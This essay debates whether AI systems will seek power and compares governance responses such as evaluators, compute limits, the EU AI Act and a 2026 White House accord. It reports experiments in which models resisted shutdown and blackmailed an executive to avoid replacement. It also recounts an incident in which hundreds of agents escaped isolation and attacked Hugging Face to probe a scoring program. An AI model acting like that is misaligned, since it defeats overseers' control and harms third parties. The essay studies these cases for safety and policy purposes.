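OpenAI's founders suspected one another of wanting to control AGI, and many people now suspect that AI systems will want control too. Steven Pinker thinks people with this worry are attributing a human failing to machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

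### Machines without ancestors

Pinker argues that intelligence finds the means to a goal but doesn't supply the goal. He attributes despots' desire for power to natural selection, which shaped human brains but not machines. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he compares the fear of AI to expecting jet planes to carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles.

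In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, but they live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy.

The elephants show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that evolution is the only way a machine could come to seek power. Pinker also expected there to be plenty of time to add safeguards, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since sped up, which weakens that part of his case, but his point about motives doesn't depend on it.

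Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the fullest version of the argument. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, or it dies. Natural selection therefore favoured animals that sought food, avoided danger and, where food was scarce, kept rivals away from it. A language model does not have to maintain itself. If the power fails, the model stops, and data centre staff have to restore it. Its goals come from its users, and developers keep the versions that users find helpful. Heylighen concludes that this selects for submission. He worries more about flattery than rebellion, since chatbots have already encouraged some users' delusions.

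However, usefulness doesn't always require submission, since people bred guard dogs to be useful too. Developers also train AI systems on tasks that a program can score, such as the mathematical proofs that Gamburd discusses. This training favours whatever earns a high score, and favours obedience only if the program detects disobedience.

### Power without an appetite for it

A machine might also seek power merely because power is useful. Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence in 2012, meaning that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The argument has four steps:

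1. An agent has a goal and chooses whatever actions serve it best.
2. More resources help with most goals, and the agent can achieve hardly any goal once somebody has switched it off.
3. An agent that understands this has a reason to gather resources and stay on, whatever its goal is.
4. It acts on that reason unless something else it values outweighs it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

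Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the middle steps into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over all the reward schemes the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

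A small example shows why most reward schemes favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up either in shutdown or in one of three other states, and the four states carry rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive.

The theorems need strong conditions:

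- The agent always follows the best possible policy and can see the full state of its world.
- The futures open to it after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after the other choice.
- For the general result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward over the long run.
- "Most" reward schemes means most rearrangements of the rewards, and each counts equally, however unlikely developers are to choose it.

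*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that later theorems cover some agents that choose imperfectly and some that learn their own goals. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone. The move that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small world in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being the best move.

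The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the fourth step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe depends on agents caring so little about people that they would disempower all of them. As evidence that language models can tell such plans are wrong, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not how it would behave in the middle of a task.

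In his best objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can wander around in but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most agents would go there, and engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. Perhaps the similarity of Dreamland's states would keep an agent from choosing it. But if so, the number of states is also a poor guide to how agents treat shutdown.

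Thorstad is right that the theorem can't serve as a forecast, but the informal argument still holds for an agent that has been given a task and no clear instruction about shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified version of that argument, arguing that convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

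Heylighen objects that no agent could remove every obstacle to making paperclips, because it would have to prepare for termites, rust, earthquakes and so on without end. He is right about that, but an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice one of them, such as an email saying that somebody will switch it off at five o'clock.

### Conduct learned from books

Heylighen expects language models to behave decently because they learn from what people write, and authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. He thinks these texts are very unlikely to include plans for murder or for overthrowing a government. But human writing includes *Macbeth*, crime novels, trial records and histories of coups, and a system that learns to continue human writing learns to continue these too. It also learns to continue decades of stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer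 HAL turns on its crew to avoid disconnection.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that models can imitate conduct such as deception but denies that they have any interests behind it. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry (2026) recalls how HAL begs and bargains as the astronaut disconnects it. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to love. He may well be right, but deceptive output can do the same damage whether or not the model wants anything.

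Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, describe this mixture of influences with Freud's model of the mind. Freud divided the mind into the id, which holds the instincts, the superego, which holds the moral rules a person has absorbed, and the ego, which mediates between them. Mossakowski and Grass find two kinds of id in a language model. One comes from the training texts, which contain human desires, hatred and violence. The other consists of the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts, such as self-preservation, and they think better training texts can't remove these subgoals. Training with human feedback adds only a thin superego, and they cite an experiment in which further training on 340 examples removed a model's protections. They see only hints of an ego, in a model's ability to choose well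 when no rule applies.

The analogy is useful for the part of the id that comes from texts, because it explains how a machine without instincts can write as if it had them. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that AI systems lack biological drives and that the comparison is only between functions. Nothing in their account corresponds to a death drive. The analogy fails for their second kind of id. Freud's id seeks immediate satisfaction and doesn't plan, but staying switched on to finish a job takes foresight, which Freud assigned to the ego. They also describe Turner and colleagues' result as an empirical finding about real systems, when it is a proof about ideal agents.

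Mossakowski and Grass's own example, Cade, shows how easily Freud's terms can mislead. Cade is built on Anthropic's Claude and has separate agents called Ego, Id and Superego. The Id reports needs such as curiosity and restlessness. Cade's operator told Mossakowski and Grass that he used Freud's terms mainly because they are so common in the training texts. An agent called Id will probably write something close to what people have written about the id, so its reports of restlessness are poor evidence of a drive.

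### Would it rather stay on?

Geoffrey Hinton has said of AI systems, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the kind of test behind this remark. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company no longer had that aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with an argument about subgoals, which treats survival as a useful means and doesn't require an instinct.

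Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, so they can better show why a model resists shutdown. If the model wants to keep running, it should resist even when staying on doesn't help with its task. If it resists only to finish the task, it should stop resisting once its instructions give shutdown priority. If it is copying a pattern from stories, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles those stories.

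In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in o3 and the two other models they tested, as we would expect if the models were only trying to finish the job. But Palisade's larger study, with 13 models and more than 100,000 runs, found that some models still interfered when the instructions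 were clearer, one of them in up to 97 per cent of runs under some wordings. Models also resisted more when the prompt included a statement that they would never run again, which is irrelevant to solving mathematics problems but would fit a story about a machine that fears death.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, tested whether AI models would resort to blackmail. Each model managed a fictional company's email, where it read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the replacement also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved.

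The assigned goal can't explain all of this. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The replacement would have carried on the same work, so blackmail did little to advance the goal. The remaining explanations are a desire to survive and a copied pattern. The plot makes copying more likely, since an affair and a deadline in the same inbox strongly suggest blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues admit that the set-up was contrived.

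One result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that explanation. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If the model were merely continuing a thriller, recognising the fiction should not have made it less likely to choose blackmail. But it may also have learned how a well-behaved subject acts in a test, which could explain the lower rate.

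Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are sceptical of such studies in general. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. Their criticism applies better to Hinton's remark than to the shutdown experiments, in which researchers varied the instructions and found that the wording mattered a great deal.

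### Seven hundred agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had real consequences, and nobody had staged a scenario to provoke it. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

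This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Knowing how the scorer works helps with almost any scored task, so agents with different assignments could all find it useful. They did not need to want to harm Hugging Face or control anyone. However, the reasons agents gave in writing may not be their real ones, a difficulty investigators share with the psychologists who asked shoppers about stockings. Training may also have led these agents to pursue a high score for its own sake, which would be closer to a desire, though a very narrow and unintended one.

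Pursuit of an assigned goal explains most of the resistance in the mathematics test and is the most likely explanation for the attack. The blackmail looks more like a copied pattern. A desire for power or survival isn't needed to explain any of this behavior, though the evidence can't rule one out. A model that resisted shutdown in many dull settings, against clear instructions and with no task left to finish, would be much better evidence of such a desire.

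Pinker and LeCun are therefore probably right that today's systems have no inherited desire for power, but this is less reassuring than they suppose. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would have been just as harmful if ambition had motivated it.

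## How should advanced technology be governed under each view?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on a research model that no customer had ever used. A law that applies only when a company sells a model would have taken effect too late. Regulators therefore must also consider earlier decisions, above all whether a company may train the model. Suppose the director who calls her laboratory's next system an existential risk wants to start a training run with ten times the computation of the last one. She would have to meet different conditions under each of the three views.

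### Show that it is safe

On the error view, before the run starts, she should publish her reasons for thinking it is safe and name the test results that would make her stop it. Her staff would follow Popper's advice to take small steps, increasing the computation gradually and testing the model at each stage. If something went wrong, every other laboratory would hear about it, and regulators would change the rules in response.

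A limited number of tests can't rule out rare failures. If an AI model behaves well in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n, because a model that failed that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. So 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate customers who set the model a million tasks a day might see a thousand failures daily. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real work, which is doubtful if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

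Aviation has a good system for learning from mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, because pilots who expected punishment would keep quiet. But the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, and in the director's case it may be very hard to tell a deliberate gamble from an honest mistake.

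The error view also requires regulators to publish their reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the American government's secrecy. Regulators have some reason to hide the exact questions in a test, since a company could train its model to answer them. They have much less reason to hide the rules, because outsiders can't find mistakes in rules they can't read.

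### Stop everyone at once

On the incentive view, the director needs a limit that also binds her rivals, a way to check that they obey it, and a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Better tests won't hold her back if she expects a rival to start the same run next week.

A run of this size takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start by checking chip sales and power use. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. A fixed limit would also weaken over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a two-year-old limit would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much computation when the limit was set.

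The penalty also has to account for violations that go undetected. If inspectors catch one violation in four, a fine must be more than four times the expected gain to deter cheating, and that could be more than the company owns. Shutting down the run or taking the chips would work better because it removes the gain.

AI companies can't safely agree among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output by competitors, and that the existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. The law has a sensible purpose, since companies that agree not to compete can also save on research and charge more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slowing frontier development would create a cartel, because only rich, established companies could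 afford to comply with the rules. Limiting only the largest training runs would address part of this objection, since small companies never attempt them, but it would still protect today's leaders from challengers.

### Take the decision away from her

If the director wants power, she will interpret the tests and the news about her rivals in whatever way lets her continue. Under the drive view, other people should therefore make the decision. Evaluators she can't choose or dismiss would judge the tests. Her staff could report her without losing their jobs, and several independent people would have to agree before anyone copied or ran the finished model.

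The drive view also suggests testing whether she has trained the model to secretly obey her, which the other two might miss. A model with no dangerous tendencies of its own could pass every ordinary safety test and still be an effective tool for domination. If a government took over the project, its officials would need the same checks.

Her motives may be mixed, so she may need all three sets of conditions. But people who settle on one diagnosis often consider only the remedies that go with it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called for international control. Marc Andreessen treated regulation as an obstacle to progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, wanted to redistribute power and refuse harmful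 systems. One text can't represent a whole movement, but the contrast shows how many remedies people can overlook when they choose a single diagnosis.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people needed a stricter rule than inspection could provide. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that Bacon's project of mastering nature had succeeded too well, giving people so much power that they now felt compelled to keep using it. He proposed giving "the prophecy of doom" more weight than the prophecy of bliss whenever the two conflict.

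Jonas argued that nature works in small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps that people may be unable to reverse. He also thought that a development becomes harder to stop once it has begun, so people are freest to refuse at the start. Above all, he held that people may gamble with their own possessions but not with the existence of humanity, which doesn't belong to them. Only averting an equally great evil could justify such a gamble; improving people's lives could not. If some of the director's advisers promised cures and others gave a serious warning of extinction, Jonas would therefore forbid the run, even if the pessimists were in the minority.

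In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objected to strong precautionary rules in general because every choice, including doing nothing, has a worst case. Forbidding the run might leave people without the medicine they need in the next pandemic. Jonas has a partial answer, since even a terrible pandemic would not end humanity. But his rule doesn't settle cases where refusing also risks extinction, for example because only better AI could have stopped an engineered plague. Someone would then have to compare probabilities after all. The rule also needs a minimum standard of evidence, because people can imagine a disastrous outcome for almost any experiment.

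### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw no realistic alternative to "relinquishment", which meant giving up some kinds of research altogether because the knowledge they pursue is too dangerous to have. He argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that small groups could use genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics without the rare materials or large factories that nuclear weapons require, and that the products of these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, might copy themselves. He hoped that scientists would swear an oath to refuse such work, like the one doctors take, and that inspectors would verify that they kept it.

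The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian state and would leave the work to people who ignored the ban. He accepted narrower bans, and pointed out that defences against computer viruses had mostly kept up with the viruses. Joy's favourite precedent, the renunciation of germ weapons, also gives his case little support, because the Soviet Union broke that treaty on an enormous scale.

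Narrow relinquishment can work, at least for a while. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked on steps towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create it without strong evidence of safety. But they gave up something that was probably at least a decade away and earned nobody any money, whereas the director would have to give up a product that investors were already paying for.

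### Better people

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose changing people's characters instead. They argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality developed in small groups, so people care most about those near them and the near future. It is also easier to do great harm than great good, since one person can kill many others in a moment but can rarely save as many. As technology gives more people the means to kill on a large scale, even a few people of bad character pose an intolerable risk. Persson and Savulescu think moral education alone works too slowly to meet this danger, and want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

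The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that good conduct has moral value only if people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu can fairly answer that some people are kind by nature and nobody thinks them less free. The practical objections are stronger. The hormone oxytocin, an early candidate for moral enhancement, seemed to make people more trusting, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011) that it made Dutch men favour their own group. That might make an arms race worse. Compassion isn't a reliable safeguard either if some people want to end human life to end suffering.

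It is also unclear who would take the drug. If one person in a million can cause a catastrophe, treating everyone else achieves very little, and that person is unlikely to volunteer. A compulsory programme might reach him, but it would let a government decide what everyone's character should be like, and Persson and Savulescu offer no way to ensure that the people in government are treated first.

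### Who guards against the guards?

Relinquishment and compulsory treatment both need an authority that nobody can defy. Jonas wondered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. The need for such an authority is the central difficulty for the drive view, because power great enough to stop every destroyer would also be ideal for someone who wanted to dominate.

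In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that if cheap technology ever let individuals destroy cities, states would need "preventive policing" good enough to stop practically every attempt. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. One badly policed country could endanger all the others, so he thinks the world would also need effective global governance. He doesn't recommend building the system now, and he acknowledges that it could make a permanent tyranny possible.

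Suppose that one in a million of the world's eight billion people wants to destroy civilisation, and that the software judges people correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. It would find nearly all 8,000 destroyers, but it would also accuse about eight million innocent people, a thousand for each real destroyer. Officers would need wide powers to question them all.

The formula for rare destroyers also applies to the authority meant to stop them. If that authority has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, the chance that it does so within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, but people who count the risk from attackers over a century should do the same for the authority. Thiel's warning about a tyrant who promises safety is reasonable to this extent.

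### Deudney's mutual checks

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are insecure both in anarchy, where their neighbours can destroy them, and in a strict hierarchy, where their rulers can. He favours a third arrangement, which he calls "negarchy", in which the parties bind one another so that none can act alone. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias, and the branches of the federal government could block each other. The example is awkward because the arrangement ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, but it had kept the peace between most of the states for about seventy years without a supreme ruler.

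For the director's run, a negarchy might mean that five independent bodies in different countries each hold a key. Suppose each body has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run and the same chance of wrongly refusing a safe one.

| Rule | Chance of approving a dangerous run | Chance of approving a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 90% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
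| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 92% |

Requiring four keys is therefore better on both counts than trusting one body. But the calculation assumes that the five bodies err independently. If all of them relied on the same faulty test, or feared the same powerful government, five keys would be little better than one. Mutual checks also suit decisions where refusing is the safe choice, and are much less useful against an attack under way, when somebody has to act within hours.

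### Buterin's decentralised defence

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people can live more freely where defence is easier than attack, as it was in the Swiss mountains. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as clean indoor air, faster vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven secure. An air filter, for example, works against a pathogen whoever released it, and does so without monitoring anyone. This adds a useful condition to differential technological development, because a surveillance network also counts as protective but gives its owner power over everyone else.

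A filter won't stop the director's run, however. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin considered what people could do if defences were not ready in time. One possibility was to temporarily cut the computing power available for AI worldwide by 90 to 99 per cent. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company's or country's chips and leave another's running.

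This is close to Deudney's idea and deals with favouritism better than most proposals, but it doesn't deal with blackmail, since any one of the three bodies could threaten to stop all the large AI chips in the world. Manufacturers would also have to build the mechanism into their chips years before anyone needed it, while their customers still had good reason to prefer chips without it.

### Laws with penalties

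The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model, require a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

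The director could still start her run, because the law requires notice and precautions but not permission. The law mainly addresses error, but it also partly addresses rivalry, because every company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet the same standard. A company with sales of €50 billion might accept a fine of €1.5 billion to finish first, but losing the European market would hurt it more. The law does least about governments that want to dominate, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes or national security.

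American states have mostly relied on disclosure and audits. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Illinois requires large developers to undergo outside audits, which guard against self-deception better than asking companies to describe themselves. But an audit's value depends on the standard it applies. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and kept another as its real policy, and he doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. Neither state can control what a rival developer in Shanghai does.

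### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control to which the companies agreed:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including checks that they don't hack other systems
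- an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism for now. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date.

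The accord is mainly a remedy for error. It covers training as well as sale, an advantage after the Hugging Face attack. The board committee might restrain an ambitious director if she doesn't choose its members. But the accord doesn't limit the size or speed of a training run, so a company that fears its rivals still has as much reason to hurry.

The choice of auditor is another weakness. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who has a reason to report favourably in order to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, examined this problem among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit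 when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Governments could use the same arrangement for AI without first deciding whether companies act from ignorance, fear or greed.

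### Amodei's proposals

Amodei accepts in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that good intentions within one company aren't enough. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control, and he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

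1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators nearly the access of employees, as some banks do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

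The steps fit the incentive view well, since they start with verification and then increase the number of companies and countries that hold back. But Amodei's reason for wanting more time belongs to the error view. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

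In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. These two conditions disperse power a little, because a company that won over the federal government would still have to answer to state legislatures and the courts.

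His plan would probably delay the director's run without forbidding it. She could go ahead once evaluators confirmed that she had taken "adequate time" to make the model safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that somebody has to decide how much time is adequate. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That doesn't prove Accenture will be lenient, but the same arrangement, in which a company pays its own evaluator, went wrong in Gujarat. A law could keep Amodei's steps but have a public body choose the evaluators, funded by a levy on all the companies.

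### Washington and Beijing

Limits on American companies can't bind all the important rivals unless China takes part. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

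These measures address misunderstanding. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese power station, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for such calls in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them talk in later crises, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads still roughly doubled over the next twenty-three years.

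The two governments have not agreed on any limit to training or any inspections. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's call does not imply support for Amodei's plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the state newspaper Global Times had described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The United States had also just tightened its controls on chip exports, which may slow a rival but also give it reason to believe that the Americans want supremacy rather than safety.

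### Where the views agree

The table compares the main measures. "Yes, if" means that people who hold the view could support the measure on that condition.

| Measure | Error view | Incentive view | Drive view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators whom the company can't choose or dismiss | Yes, they find mistakes | Yes, they let rivals check one another | Yes, they restrain leaders | **All support** |
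| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, everyone learns | Yes, if rivals must report too | Yes, leaders would hide accidents | **All support** |
| Vaccines, filters and secure software | Yes, they allow for mistakes | Yes, a rival's accident does less harm | Yes, attacks do less harm | **All support** |
| Verified limits on the largest runs | Yes, if researchers use the time and can revise the limit | Yes, this is the main remedy | Yes, if no single party controls the limit | **All support, on conditions** |
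| Punishing companies for accidents they report | No, they would stop reporting | Yes, if carelessness would otherwise pay | Yes, if the risk was deliberate | **Conflict** |
| Sharing technical advances with rivals | Yes, more people can find faults | No, if it helps a rival catch up and speeds the race | No, if it arms someone who wants to dominate | **Conflict** |
| One central authority over all large runs | Only if outsiders can criticise and correct it | Yes, if it can enforce the limit on everyone | No, it would attract people who want power | **Conflict** |
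| Giving up a technology for good | No, people may learn to make it safe | Only if every rival gives it up | Yes, for the most dangerous ones | **Conflict** |
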